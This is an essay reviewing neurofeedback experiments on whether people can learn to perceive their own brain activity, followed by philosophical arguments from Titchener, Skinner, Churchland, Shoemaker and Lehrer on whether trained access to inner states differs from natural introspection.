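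A predicted number also gives researchers more information than the "A" or "B" of the alpha experiments, since a prediction of 6 is closer to a reading of 7 than a prediction of 2 is. But the design has a weakness that Kamiya's bell procedure did not. The trainee has been trying to produce a particular state, so she knows what she was attempting, and perhaps how well it went, before she makes her prediction.

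### Judgements without training

To find out what feedback adds, researchers need to know how well people judge their brain activity without it. MacDuffie, Knodt and colleagues (2019), in *Self-rated amygdala activity*, asked 63 students at Duke University to rate the response of their own amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that reacts to threats. The students had already matched pictures of faces and, at other times, simple shapes in the scanner. The researchers measured how much more active the amygdala was when the pictures were angry or fearful faces than when they were shapes.

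After the scan, the students watched a short video about this response and saw a chart of the results from more than a thousand earlier participants. They then rated themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was average. Among the 62 students in the analysis, the correlation between these ratings and the scans was almost exactly zero for both the left amygdala (p = 0.98) and the right (p = 0.91). With a group this size, the researchers would probably have detected a correlation of 0.35 or more, so any link was probably weak.

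Students who thought their amygdala was more active than average did report more stress and more symptoms of depression, and those who placed themselves far from the average in either direction tended to be more anxious. The measured response predicted none of this, even among all 1,256 people in the wider study. The students were probably guessing their brain activity from their general mood. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Brain Scanning vs. Self-Rated Brain Activity*, points out that this was easier because they had just learned from the video that a strongly reacting amygdala is a sign of vulnerability to depression and anxiety.

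The students also faced a harder question than people in training studies do. A student who could feel every rise and fall in her amygdala's response would still need to know about a thousand other people's responses to tell whether hers was larger than average. Each student also gave only one rating, for a task lasting six and a half minutes. The study shows that people don't start out with accurate beliefs about how their brains compare with other people's, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell when their own activity changes.

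Neuroskeptic suspected that people couldn't report their brain activity at first but might learn to with something like biofeedback. Researchers in Switzerland had already tried a version of this.

### A cursor that moves without the body

A person who has just thrown a ball can judge the throw from the feeling in her arm before she sees where the ball lands. In *Performance monitoring for brain-computer-interface actions*, Schurger, Gale and colleagues (2016, in print 2017) tested whether people can also judge an action that involves no bodily movement and so gives no such feeling. Participants moved a cursor on a screen using their brain activity, and could watch it while they were learning. In the main part of the experiment, they controlled the cursor for six seconds without seeing it, estimated where it had ended up, and then saw its true position. According to Muñoz-Moldes and Cleeremans,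 they gave the estimate on a scale from 1 to 10.

In the first half of the experiment, participants relied mainly on where the cursor had stopped on earlier trials. Someone whose cursor usually stopped near 7 would tend to say 7. In the second half, participants' estimates moved significantly closer to the true position and further from the usual one. Schurger and colleagues concluded that people can monitor how well they are doing even when they don't move.

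The move away from the usual position makes this more convincing. If the participants had only become steadier at controlling the cursor, guesses from memory would also have become more accurate, but they would have stayed near the usual position. So the participants had probably started to use something about the trial they had just finished, though it is unclear what. A participant whose attention drifted for half of the six seconds could infer that the cursor had not gone far. Faint muscle tension, like the thumb twitches that Hefferline and Perera recorded, might also have produced sensations without any visible movement.

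Stirner, Gurevitch and colleagues (2022), in *An investigation of awareness and metacognition in neurofeedback*, set out to test awareness theory. They used an EEG measure, designed with the help of other scans, as a stand-in for amygdala activity. Ten participants did up to twenty training runs. On each trial they estimated the signal level, represented as a thermometer, and rated their confidence.

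The estimates correlated with the true level, even after the researchers controlled for the level on the previous trial. People were also more confident when their estimates were more accurate, which is some evidence that they could tell a good judgement from a guess. But neither their control of the signal nor the accuracy of their estimates improved with training.

This mildly supports the idea that people have some access to their brain states, but it counts against the idea that feedback creates that access, because there is no sign that training improved the participants' predictions. They may have known in the ordinary way whether they felt tense or calm and expected the thermometer reading to match. Controlling for one previous trial also removes only the influence of the most recent memory. If the signal tended to fall during a run, for example, a participant who had noticed the pattern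 could predict part of the fall without sensing anything. With only ten participants, the researchers could also easily have missed a modest improvement from training.

### Drawing in the mind

Muñoz-Moldes and colleagues used the same order of events in an fMRI scanner in Maastricht and compared each prediction with both the true reading and the trainee's recent results. They trained people to control the supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that becomes active when people imagine moving. Of the eleven people who joined, the researchers left out one who did a different version of the task, one who did not finish and one who did not follow the instructions. The remaining eight had three training sessions in a 7-tesla scanner, which gives a considerably clearer signal than the more common 3-tesla kind.

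Each session began with an eight-minute scan in which participants imagined drawing, tapped their fingers or rested. From the part of the region that responded more to imagined drawing than to tapping or rest, the researchers picked the thirty voxels with the clearest response. They then worked out how much the signal rose during a good block of imagined drawing and treated this as the person's maximum for the day. (They used the upper quartile of the blocks instead of the single best one, in case people became tired later.) The reading on each training trial was

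reading = 10 × (rise in signal on this trial ÷ maximum rise)

If a person's maximum was a 2 per cent rise and the signal rose by 1.6 per cent, the reading was 8. The scale ran from 0 to 12 so that people could see when they had gone past their maximum.

On each trial the participant rested for 16 seconds, then heard "six" or "nine" and tried to reach that reading by imagining drawing for another 16 seconds. A few seconds later she moved a marker along the scale to predict her reading. She rated her confidence in the prediction from 50 per cent ("guess") to 100 per cent ("totally sure"), and then saw the true reading for two seconds. The researchers reminded participants that the confidence rating was about the prediction, not whether they had reached the target. Each person did 180 trials over the three sessions, half for each target. The researchers told participants which answers to give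 on one trial in ten, to check their attention, so each person made about 160 predictions of her own.

People gained some control, mainly over the lower target. In the first session their readings averaged 7.86 when they aimed for 6 and 8.47 when they aimed for 9, so the two levels barely differed. By the third session the average for the lower target had fallen to 6.54, and six of the eight people had improved at it. The average for the higher target rose by 0.42, but the margin of error included no change.

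Their predictions also improved. The average prediction was 2.81 points away from the true reading in the first session and 1.87 points away in the third, and the error fell for all eight people. An error of 1.87 points was still large, since the two targets were only three points apart.

### Memory or perception

A trainee could reduce her error by remembering her recent results, so a smaller error doesn't show that she perceived anything. Muñoz-Moldes and colleagues therefore calculated, for every trial, the average of the last five readings for the same target. Suppose a trainee's last five readings when aiming for 6 averaged 6, and the true reading on the next trial is 8. A prediction of 6 would fit memory, while a prediction of 8 would fit perception. A trial on which the true reading matches the recent average can't be used to distinguish the two, because both would lead to the same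 prediction.

Predictions were closer to the recent average than to the true reading in all three sessions. Two of the eight people were exceptions, but only in the last session. So people relied mostly on memory, or on something that produced similar predictions.

The evidence for perception is that, as training went on, predictions moved closer to both the recent average and the true reading, but the distance to the true reading shrank more. By the third session it had shrunk by 0.53 points more, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.88. The researchers concluded that knowledge of past results can't account for all of the improvement. They argue that regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, would not explain why one distance shrank more than the other.

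But steadier control would explain it. Suppose that a trainee always predicts her recent average, which is 7. In the first session her readings alternate between 4 and 10, so she is wrong by three points each time. By the third session they alternate between 6 and 8, so she is wrong by one point. Her predictions are now two points closer to her readings and still match her average, but she has perceived nothing in either session. Steadier control would not explain the result of Schurger and colleagues, whose participants moved away from their usual position, whereas the predictions in Maastricht moved closer to the recent average.

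The scale could produce a similar effect, because the researchers set a new maximum at each session. If a person's maximum rose from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, a variation of 0.3 per cent in her signal would shrink from three points on the scale to two. The errors of anyone predicting from memory would shrink by the same proportion.

The published averages don't show whether readings became less variable, but the researchers have made the readings and predictions available, so it should be possible to check. The most useful test would be whether people predicted higher than their own recent average on the trials when the reading was higher. Stirner's analysis came closer to this by testing whether estimates predicted the signal after accounting for the previous trial.

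There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. The study had only eight participants, although each did many trials. The researchers chose several of their comparisons after seeing preliminary results and describe them as a guide to exploring the data. They tracked the last five trials, but a trainee might remember more or fewer. People predicted more accurately when they came closer to the target, which would happen if they tended to predict the number they had been aiming for.

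### Confidence that did not move

Within each session, participants were no more confident in their best predictions than in their worst. Their average confidence also barely changed, from 69.95 per cent in the first session to 70.5 per cent in the third, even though their predictions had improved.

If trainees had been perceiving their brain activity, they would probably have had a clearer impression on some trials than on others, and been more confident on those. A trainee who predicts from memory can't tell when the reading is about to depart from her average, so she has no reason to be more confident on one trial than on another. The flat confidence ratings therefore fit the memory explanation well.

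They don't prove it, because people can have information without knowing how good it is, as Peirce and Jastrow did with small differences in pressure. Muñoz-Moldes and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the task also played a part, since people who do well at a hard task tend to underestimate themselves and people who do badly tend to overestimate. They recommend paying participants for accurate confidence ratings. Being 70 per cent sure may also be hard to interpret when the prediction is a point on a 13-point scale. Someone who predicts 6 and gets 7 could reasonably think she was right or wrong, whereas an answer of "A" or "B" is always either right or wrong.

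The confidence of Stirner's participants did match their accuracy, which makes it hard to draw a general lesson. They judged a different part of the brain, measured with a different instrument. If they based their estimates on how tense they felt, their confidence may have rested on a more familiar feeling than any that comes with activity in the supplementary motor area.

### Knowing how hard one imagined

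Even if the Maastricht trainees were using more than memory, they may not have been sensing their brain activity. Like Kotchoubey's patients, they could have judged each attempt by their own effort, since a trainee would know whether she had pictured the drawing vividly and kept at it for the full 16 seconds. The feedback would have taught her how many points on the scale to expect from a given effort.

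This kind of judgement involves introspection, since only the trainee knows at first hand how vividly she imagined the drawing. But she could already introspect on that before the experiment began. She learned how her imagining relates to a machine's reading, and an outsider who also knew this could make the same prediction after hearing her describe each attempt.

Researchers could test this by having trainees rate the vividness of each attempt, or the effort they put into it, before predicting the reading. If researchers could estimate the true reading just as well from the rating alone as from the rating and prediction together, the trainee would have had no separate access to her brain activity. If the prediction improved the estimate, they would still have to rule out sensations from the muscles. Muñoz-Moldes and colleagues watched participants' hands for movement in a session outside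 the scanner but couldn't measure muscle activity during training. They point out that they chose voxels that responded more to imagined drawing than to finger tapping, which controls for obvious movement but not for slight tension.

### Trying and sensing

A prediction shows how accurate a trainee is, but not what the attempt was like for her. In *Differential Subjective Experiences in Learners and Non-learners in Frontal Alpha Neurofeedback*, Davelaar, Barnby and colleagues (2018) interviewed people about their experience immediately after a single five-minute session. Participants kept their eyes open and tried to strengthen the alpha rhythm at the front of the head. A bar showed the strength of their alpha, and a bell rang repeatedly while it stayed above a threshold. The researchers suggested no strategy.

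The interviews lasted about ten minutes. The interviewer asked participants to imagine themselves back in the session and say exactly what they had done, repeated their words back for correction, and asked them to describe any feeling or image more precisely. Davelaar and colleagues thought this necessary because earlier studies had often reduced people's accounts to single words. "Relaxation", for instance, could mean that someone felt relaxed or was trying to relax.

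To decide who had learned, the researchers calculated a running total of each person's alpha over the session. The total rises in a straight line if alpha stays constant and curves upward if alpha increases. The researchers counted four of the sixteen people as learners because a curve fitted those people's totals better than a straight line did.

The twelve non-learners talked much more about trying, making 24 such statements, while the four learners made two between them. One non-learner described willing the bar to move. Learners spoke more of being aware of things, such as the beeps, the experimenter's presence in the room or a sensation in the stomach. Davelaar and colleagues describe this as a range from trying to sensing, with success more likely toward the sensing end. But the learners also reported trying things, such as staring at something until their eyes went out of focus, and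 switching from counting sheep to naming colours and doing arithmetic.

The numbers are small. A difference in "trying" at least this large would appear by chance about three times in a hundred, but the researchers compared eight topics, so the probability of at least one such difference arising by chance is roughly one in five. The experiment also had no sham feedback. Maaz and colleagues found that alpha often rises during a session whether or not the feedback is real, so some of the four learners may simply have settled into the task.

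On Davelaar's theory, a trainee comes to notice a distinctive experience that accompanies the reward. After enough pairings the experience itself becomes rewarding, and she can keep practising without the equipment. If that is right, she should by then be able to predict the reading from the experience. Yet learners mostly reported sensing sounds, surroundings and bodily feelings, and nothing in the interviews shows that these sensations changed with their alpha. Davelaar and colleagues also tentatively advise trainers to encourage awareness but to discourage trainees from anticipating the feedback. If they are right, asking for predictions during training might interfere with learning control, though in the experiments described above people made their predictions only after the attempt was over.

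Another study that Davelaar and colleagues describe compared experience with a brain signal more directly. Ten people with an average of about 18 years of meditation practice watched a display of activity in their posterior cingulate cortex, a region toward the back of the brain, and noted how it corresponded to their experience. They reported distraction and trying to control the experience when activity was high, and undistracted awareness and "effortless doing" when it was low. But they could see the display before they reported, so it could have influenced what they said.

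The same is true of Davelaar's learners. The threshold for the bell was the person's average alpha over the preceding minute, so someone whose alpha was rising would have heard more bells than someone whose alpha was steady. A person who hears the bell often has less reason to keep trying and more reason to feel calm and pleased. The learners may therefore have described a different experience because the bells had signalled that they were succeeding.

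### Reports that follow the feedback

Polychroni, Konishi and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?*, tested whether feedback on people's performance influences their reports of their own minds. Forty people pressed a key in time with a square that appeared every 1.3 seconds. After every fifth press, a green or red circle supposedly showed whether they had been doing well, but the colours were random, half green and half red for everyone. After every 15 or 20 presses, the researchers asked participants whether their minds had been wandering just before the question and how sure they were.

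People were more likely to say that their minds had been wandering after a red circle than after a green one. The odds were about one and a half times as high, which would raise a rate of 50 per cent to about 59 per cent. People who said they had been concentrating were also less sure of it after a red circle, by about six points on a 100-point scale. Only two of the forty people thought the feedback was random, and 26 said they found it helpful.

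The red circle might have distracted people or hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, so Polychroni and colleagues ran a second experiment online, with 111 people and no circles. On some trials they delayed the square by about a third of a second after the key press, which made the press seem too early. People again reported more mind-wandering after a delay, but the effect was smaller, equivalent to a rise from 50 to 55 per cent. They were also again a little less sure that they had been concentrating.

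The reports did carry some information, since in both experiments people also reported more mind-wandering when their timing really had been more erratic. Polychroni and colleagues note that such reports go with distinct patterns of brain activity and with changes in pupil size. They suggest that people combine what they can sense of their own minds with what they expect from their performance, and rely more on performance when the inner evidence is weak. Someone who isn't sure whether she was concentrating may reasonably take an apparent mistake as a sign that she wasn't. The researchers point out that this can be a good way to learn about one's own mind, though it will sometimes be wrong.

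The experiments didn't train participants or test whether the influence of false feedback lasts. But feedback training relies on feedback making people's reports more accurate, and here reports moved toward feedback that carried no information. Similarly, MacDuffie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people given a fictitious test result showing a genetic predisposition to depression recalled more symptoms than people given the opposite result.

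When trainees make a prediction before seeing the feedback, that trial's reading can't influence their report, as it could in Davelaar's interviews. Readings from earlier trials can still influence it. A trainee who has just had five low readings may predict a sixth, and may also come to feel that her imagery is weak. Muñoz-Moldes and colleagues propose adding trials without feedback and groups given false feedback to measure how much such expectations contribute. With false feedback, a trainee who predicts from memory would come to predict the false readings. A trainee who senses something about her own activity might learn the wrong scale, but her predictions should still rise and fall with the true signal.

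## Whether trained access differs in kind from natural access

Edward Titchener, B. F. Skinner and Paul Churchland all thought, for different reasons, that people learn much of their natural introspection. If so, an ability to tell when one's alpha is high or one's heart is beating wouldn't be a mere imitation of introspection just because feedback training produced it. The ability would still seem unlike ordinary self-knowledge, because a person who knows that she is bored or in pain doesn't seem to have learned it from anyone and needs no recording to confirm it.

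Three hypothetical trainees all score well above chance. Ruth does an alpha task in which the state usually repeats from one trial to the next, and she answers with whatever state the experimenter reported on the previous trial. Daniel judges whether flashes are in time with his heart by feeling his pulse beat against his chest wall. Nora learned by Kamiya's method to name her alpha state, and she is still right on eight trials out of ten after the experimenters switch off the feedback and make the waiting times uninformative. She says she is guessing, and that "A" feels no different from "B".

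### Titchener's trained observers

The first experimental psychologists assumed that introspection needed training. Wilhelm Wundt, who trained a generation of them in his laboratory, reputedly refused data from anyone who had made fewer than 10,000 introspections there. His student Titchener, the leading practitioner of the method in the United States, began a course of exercises in *Experimental Psychology* (1901) that ran to four volumes and about 1,600 pages. He compared the untrained observer to a chemist's new assistant, whom nobody would trust with a delicate measurement. In *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended*, Schwitzgebel (2004) returned to these exercises to see whether such training could help the study of consciousness today.

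One of Titchener's exercises closely resembles feedback training. When two pure tones sound together, a listener can sometimes hear a third, quieter one, called a difference tone. Its pitch matches that of a tone of frequency U − L, where U and L are the frequencies of the upper and lower tones. Titchener started his students on tones of 1,584 and 1,980 cycles a second, which give a difference tone of 396, two octaves below the lower tone and fairly easy to hear. They then moved to harder intervals, quieter and shorter sounds, and a fainter tone at 2L − U, which is 1,188 for the same pair. To check a student, the instructor could play several tones and ask which was closest in pitch to the one she claimed to hear.

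Kamiya's method was much like Titchener's. In both, subjects practised a great deal at making private judgements that the experimenter could check. Kamiya got the right answer from a recording of the subject's brain, whereas Titchener could work it out from the acoustics. Readers can try Titchener's training in Schwitzgebel's online version, *Difference Tone Training*.

He doubts, however, that the students were introspecting. Listening for a difference tone feels to him like listening for any faint sound, and a student could become expert at it without thinking about her own mind. The tone is usually thought to arise in the ear and not in the air, but that doesn't make listening for it introspection. Similarly, someone whose eyes have adapted to yellow light may judge a white cup to be blue. The blue is in a sense only in her mind, but she is still making a judgement about the cup.

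Schwitzgebel defends the training on other grounds. A newcomer asked to describe what she hears when a piano plays two notes would be baffled, because her experience is far richer than her vocabulary. Learning to pick out difference tones lets her identify and name one part of that experience. So the exercise counts as introspective training for someone who wants to know about her own hearing, even if reporting a difference tone is not itself introspection. Similarly, when Daniel feels for his pulse, he may be introspecting no more than if he were listening for a faint sound, but once he can pick out the thump, he can also attend to what it feels like.

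The student who now hears the difference tone may not have experienced it at all before, or her experience may have been the same all along and only her judgement has improved. Schwitzgebel finds both extremes implausible, and he sees no simple way to decide whether a listener who reports no difference tone fails to experience it or fails to notice it. Murphy and Bird face the same problem when they try to separate people who start to feel their heartbeats from people who learn to recognise heartbeats they already felt.

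Another exercise had no outside check. Students sat in a dark room for five minutes, stared at a window for twenty seconds, closed their eyes and reported the colours that followed. Titchener wrote that beginners' reports were chaotic but that practised observers came to agree on a sequence of blue, green, yellow, red, blue and green. In 1913 Homuth, who insisted on months of practice, described mainly blue alternating with reddish and pinkish violets. In the 1920s Berry reviewed the literature, tested his own observers and concluded that there was no consistent sequence. In 1937 Robertson and Fry found a sequence close to Titchener's, and psychologists dropped the question without settling it.

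Titchener told his students to repeat the exercise until their reports were alike, so their agreement could have come from better observation or from knowing what he expected. After Schwitzgebel read how an ambiguous line drawing should appear, it mostly did appear that way to him, and he can't tell whether he now judges his experience better or whether the description changed it. He still recommends reviving introspective training, but he thinks researchers need a way to tell which reports are trustworthy.

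Titchener defined introspection as the observation of conscious processes. By that definition neither Ruth nor Nora introspects, since Ruth doesn't observe anything and there is no conscious process for Nora to observe. Titchener's students also began with ordinary hearing and sight, so any success he had with them shows that training can extend introspection, not that it can create it.

### How people learn words for inner states

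In a 1945 essay excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, Skinner asked how anyone learns the word "toothache" from people who cannot feel the ache. Other people teach a child to use a word by approving or correcting what she says, and they can only go by what they observe. They may see the cause of the feeling, such as a hard blow, and teach her to say "That hurts." They may see her put a hand to her jaw or hear her groan. A person can also learn words for her own visible actions and keep using them when only she can sense what she is doing, or extend a word from public things to inner ones that resemble them.

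One of Skinner's examples is a blind man who learns the names of objects by touch from a teacher who can see them. The lesson works because what the man feels reliably corresponds to what the teacher sees. Feedback training has the same structure. The experimenter watches the EEG while the trainee goes by whatever she can feel, and if the two match often enough, she learns to use "A" and "B" correctly.

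If this is how people learn to talk about their inner states, natural access is trained too, and by a less accurate method. Caregivers teach a child emotion words by guessing her feelings from her face, and Skinner accepted that they sometimes guess wrong. He thought this was why words for private events had never formed a stable vocabulary. The electrocardiogram used in heartbeat training is a much more reliable sign of a heartbeat than a groan is of a toothache.

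Skinner's account is more convincing about how people learn words for feelings than about the feelings themselves. A baby with a sore tooth is in pain before she can say so, and adults can teach her the word only because the pain already makes her cry. High alpha has no comparable outward sign, and the trainee may have no feeling for the experimenter to name. The comparison with the child therefore holds only if high alpha already feels different to the trainee.

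This kind of training can also attach a word to the wrong thing. The teacher knows whether the answer was right but not what prompted it, so a child might learn to say "That hurts" at the sight of blood. This has happened to Ruth, whose answers depend on the experimenter's last announcement. Daniel is like the blind man with his objects. Nora's case is more awkward, because Skinner thought society makes people conscious, in the sense of reacting to their own behaviour, by teaching them to describe what they are doing. If brain rhythms count as behaviour, then on his view Nora is aware of hers simply because she has learned to name them correctly. Most people would hesitate to call that awareness when she says she feels nothing.

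### Introspecting a brain state under its scientific name

Churchland went further in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985). He agreed that people learn most of the distinctions they make among their own mental states, often slowly, but added that everyday psychological vocabulary is a kind of theory, so a better theory could improve introspection with the same nervous system. In his example, a child hears a symphony as a single voice but, conducting it forty years later, hears chords and their parts. Similarly, someone who had mastered a completed neuroscience might come to notice the dopamine level in part of her brain without inferring it.

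The argument assumes that mental states are brain states. If they are, people have been introspecting their brains all along under other descriptions. Churchland compares this to temperature, which is the average energy of moving molecules. A person can learn to feel that the air is about 21 °C, and could also learn to report that its molecules have an average energy of about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, because her skin responds to the same property in either case. He says introspecting a brain state would feel exactly like introspecting a mental state.

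Churchland proposed a test using Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's character who knows everything about the brain but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Experimenters would produce in her the brain activity that other people call a sensation of red, which Churchland imagines as a 90-hertz spiking frequency in a particular network. If she could correctly identify this state and others new to her by introspection alone, her knowledge of the brain would have become part of her introspection. He thinks this is possible because skilled musicians, when told the name of a chord they have never heard, can imagine its sound and then pick it out from several others.

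This test is stricter than any in the feedback experiments. Nora practised on hundreds of examples of high and low alpha. Mary would have to recognise a state the first time she was in it, so she could not pass by repeating the last answer or by learning the experimenter's label for a familiar feeling.

Churchland's argument is weaker for alpha than for red. He expected a better vocabulary to mark distinctions that people's senses can already make, but a trainee's nervous system may not use the strength of her alpha at all. Alpha may also not be identical with any mental state, since Orne's group found that the same mental arithmetic raised alpha in some people and lowered it in others.

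Some philosophers deny that anyone can introspect the brain. Mandik (2006) sets Churchland's claim against the transparency thesis, on which a person who looks at a blue square and then examines her experience finds only the blueness and squareness she takes the square to have. But if that is true, it limits everyone's introspection, so it gives no reason to rank trained access below natural access. *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection*, a reply that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, accepts that people might learn to report dopamine levels in a "quasi-introspective way". The word "quasi" suggests that something would still be missing, and there are several arguments about what that is.

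### Whether a rational mind could lack self-knowledge

Natural introspection may not be a detector at all. Sydney Shoemaker argued for this view in lectures published in 1994, including *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture II*. He rejected both the view that the mind is transparent to itself, which he called Cartesian, and the view that introspection works broadly like perception. If it worked like perception, he argued, there could be "self-blind" people. As Byrne and Paul (2015) explain in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, an MIT seminar handout, a self-blind person understands what beliefs and sensations are, as a blind person can understand what colours are, but has no introspective access to her own.

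Shoemaker thought that no rational person could be like this. Another handout from the seminar (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2015) sets out his argument. Rational people revise their beliefs to keep them consistent, and to remove an inconsistency rationally they must know what they believe. Suppose a woman believes that a shop closes at six and then sees its lights on at seven. One objection is that an automatic process might adjust her beliefs without her knowing that she has any. The reply is that she may also do something deliberate, such as telephoning the shop to check, which makes sense only if she knows that she is unsure.

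A further argument uses Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." A rational but self-blind person would see that this is a foolish thing to say, so she would learn to say "I believe it is raining" whenever she was ready to say that it is raining. Nobody could tell her from a person with ordinary self-knowledge. If Shoemaker is right, having a belief and being rational are enough for knowing that one has the belief, so this knowledge could not come from a separate ability that training might add.

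Critics have attacked both arguments. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) objects that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. The woman who learns what to say may know what she believes, but she could have worked it out from evidence about herself, so she might still be self-blind. One can also accept that self-blindness is impossible but explain this by what rationality requires of a thinker, without treating a belief and the knowledge of it as the same thing. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, quoted in a third handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, describe a simple mechanism that would give people knowledge of their beliefs. It takes a stored belief, such as "the shop is shut", puts "I believe that" in front of it and stores the result as a new belief. This mechanism would be a detector, even though everyone has one from early in life.

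Even if Shoemaker's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that trained access differs in kind from natural access. His case is strongest for beliefs, and nobody has to know their alpha rhythm or pulse to be rational. People who feel their heartbeats without training could also have lacked that ability. According to the University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004), his critique of the perceptual model includes the points that introspection has no organ and no sensory appearances. Daniel's heartbeat detection has both, since he feels the beat through his skin. The same would be true of someone who had always felt it there.

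The argument therefore separates knowledge of one's beliefs from knowledge of one's heart or alpha, however people acquire either. It applies to one part of Daniel's case. He didn't need feedback to know that he was feeling a thump, and if feeling something already involves being aware of it, no training could have given him that awareness. The feedback taught him only that the thump was his heart. Neither Ruth nor Nora can perceive her alpha, but Nora has found a way of answering that doesn't require her to perceive it.

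### Mr Truetemp

In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, Mr Truetemp has a tiny device in his head that he doesn't know about. It measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate beliefs about it. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why he thinks so and has never checked. Howard Sankey explains that the case targets process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Truetemp's beliefs pass that test, but Lehrer thinks they are clearly not knowledge, because Truetemp has no reason to trust them.

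Nora seems to be in the same position. An "A" occurs to her, it is usually right, and she cannot say why. If Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, then Nora doesn't know her alpha, and feedback has taught her to guess accurately without giving her self-knowledge.

But Nora, unlike Truetemp, remembers hundreds of trials on which the experimenter told her she was right. She can reason that her hunches about alpha are usually correct, so this one probably is too. That is a good reason to believe her answer, and Truetemp could get the same kind of reason by checking his hunches against a thermometer. When Nora reasons this way, though, she infers her alpha from her hunch and her past accuracy, even if she introspects the hunch itself. Anyone who heard her say "A" and knew her scores could make the same inference.

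Lehrer's argument can't rest on ignorance of the mechanism, because nobody knows how they can tell that they are hungry, and the argument would then rule out ordinary introspection along with Nora's. Truetemp's correct beliefs simply arrive, whereas someone blind from infancy whose sight is restored by surgery has to practise, compare what he sees with what he touches, and learn which impressions to trust. If someone had done all that with a sense of temperature, it would be much less obvious that he lacked knowledge. Daniel is already in that position, since he can point to the sensation he relies on and remembers how often it has been right.

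Hefferline and Perera's subject resembles Truetemp more closely than Nora does, because he responded to his thumb twitches while believing he was answering a tone. Ruth, by contrast, understands why she is right, but her reason has nothing to do with the present state of her brain.

### A new label or a new experience

Another objection is that the trainee only learns what to call something she could already feel, as most of Kamiya's subjects may have done. This is a good objection to the claim that feedback creates introspective access from nothing, but it does less to show that trained access differs in kind from natural access, because on Skinner's account ordinary people also learn words for feelings they already had. Learning a label can also help people notice more. Titchener's student has to know roughly what a difference tone sounds like before she can find it, and Churchland's conductor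 hears more because he has the concepts of harmony. Once Daniel knows which sensation is his heart, he can notice when it races on the stairs and when it stops racing.

Nora's case reverses the objection, because she has a reliable label but no experience to go with it. People with blindsight are in a similar position, so natural abilities can lack experience as completely as hers does. But they don't count their correct guesses as seeing, and she has no better reason to count hers as introspection.

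### An instrument to set and correct the skill

A trainee also depends on equipment. Nora's answers could not be judged right or wrong until someone attached electrodes to her, whereas people introspected for thousands of years without them. The objection is that a skill that needs a machine to calibrate it and keep it accurate belongs partly to the machine.

In *Calibrating Introspection*, Maja Spener (2015) discusses introspection in the terms scientists use for instruments. Scientists calibrate a thermometer by putting it in melting ice and checking that it reads zero. Introspection is difficult to check this way because nobody has independent access to the experience. Mckilliam (2025) cites Spener's paper among those of sceptics who think the privacy of experience and the complexity of introspection make introspective errors impossible to detect, in practice or even in principle. Bayne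 quotes Spener's view that philosophers and psychologists routinely overestimate how far introspection can be trusted.

On this view, a trainee's dependence on an instrument is an advantage. Daniel has compared his judgements with an electrocardiogram, while most people have never compared their reports of boredom or calm with anything. Similarly, in his exercises Titchener could check whether a student had heard a difference tone, but he had no way to find out whether his observers were right about the colours they reported after a bright light, even when they agreed.

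The advantage is narrower than it seems, though. The electrocardiogram checks what Daniel says about his heart, and the EEG checks what Nora says about her alpha. Neither checks whether Daniel feels a thump or whether Nora really feels nothing. If introspection is about one's own mind, the instruments calibrate a closely related judgement rather than an introspective one.

According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *what are you noticing when you adjust* (2013), Spener argued in a critique of his book that people have good introspective knowledge where their practical skills rely on it. She calls these skills "introspection-reliant abilities". For instance, a person focusing binoculars on a bird turns the wheel until the view looks sharp. If she usually gets it right, she can presumably tell when her view is blurred. But as Schwitzgebel's title suggests, she may be noticing how much of the bird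 she can make out and not thinking about her experience at all. If Spener is right, everyday success and failure correct natural introspection too, only more slowly and less precisely than a machine corrects Nora.

How long the trainee needs the machine also matters. Epstein and Stein's subjects got worse when the feedback stopped, so they were still relying partly on the equipment. Nora has stayed accurate without feedback. Similarly, a violinist who learned to play in tune with an electronic tuner and no longer needs it has a good ear of her own.

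### What the three trainees have

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conditions for introspection separate the three more sharply than their scores do.

| Condition | Ruth copies the last answer | Daniel feels his pulse in his chest | Nora names the state but feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgement is about one's own mind | No | Yes for the thump, no for the heart | Only if her alpha state is also a mental state |
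| The method works only on oneself | No, anyone who heard the last answer could use it | Yes for the thump, but a hand on his chest would also find the heartbeat | Yes, as far as the tests show |
| The state is current or very recent | No, she reports the last trial and assumes nothing has changed | Yes | Yes |
| The method detects a state that already existed | No, her present alpha plays no part | Yes | Yes, unless she brings the state about without noticing |
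| The method is fairly direct | No | Yes for the thump, with a further step to the heart | Apparently, unless she reasons from her past scores |
| It involves a special act of reflection | No | Yes, if he attends to how his chest feels | Doubtful, since she finds nothing to attend to |

Ruth fails every condition, although she might score highest of the three if the state repeated often enough. Daniel meets them all when he reports what he feels, but he fails the requirement about the mind when he reports on his heart, just as he would if he had felt his heart since childhood. Whether Nora meets them depends on whether high alpha is a mental state and whether introspection requires experience, and the conditions don't settle either question.

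### How access began and how it works now

Some people detect their heartbeats without training. If one of them felt the same thump as Daniel, judged it as accurately and was confident on the same trials, the two would differ only in how they acquired the ability. An argument that trained access differs in kind would have to rely on that history.

The complaints that a trainee needed teaching and that a machine did the teaching are both about how she acquired the ability. The best answer to both comes from Skinner and Churchland, who point out that ordinary people needed teaching too. The objection about labels is also mostly about how the ability was acquired, since it concerns what the feedback added to what the trainee could already do. How a person acquired an ability can still affect how far she should trust her judgements. Here, Daniel has more reason to trust his than his untrained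 neighbour does, because Daniel knows his record and the neighbour may never have checked.

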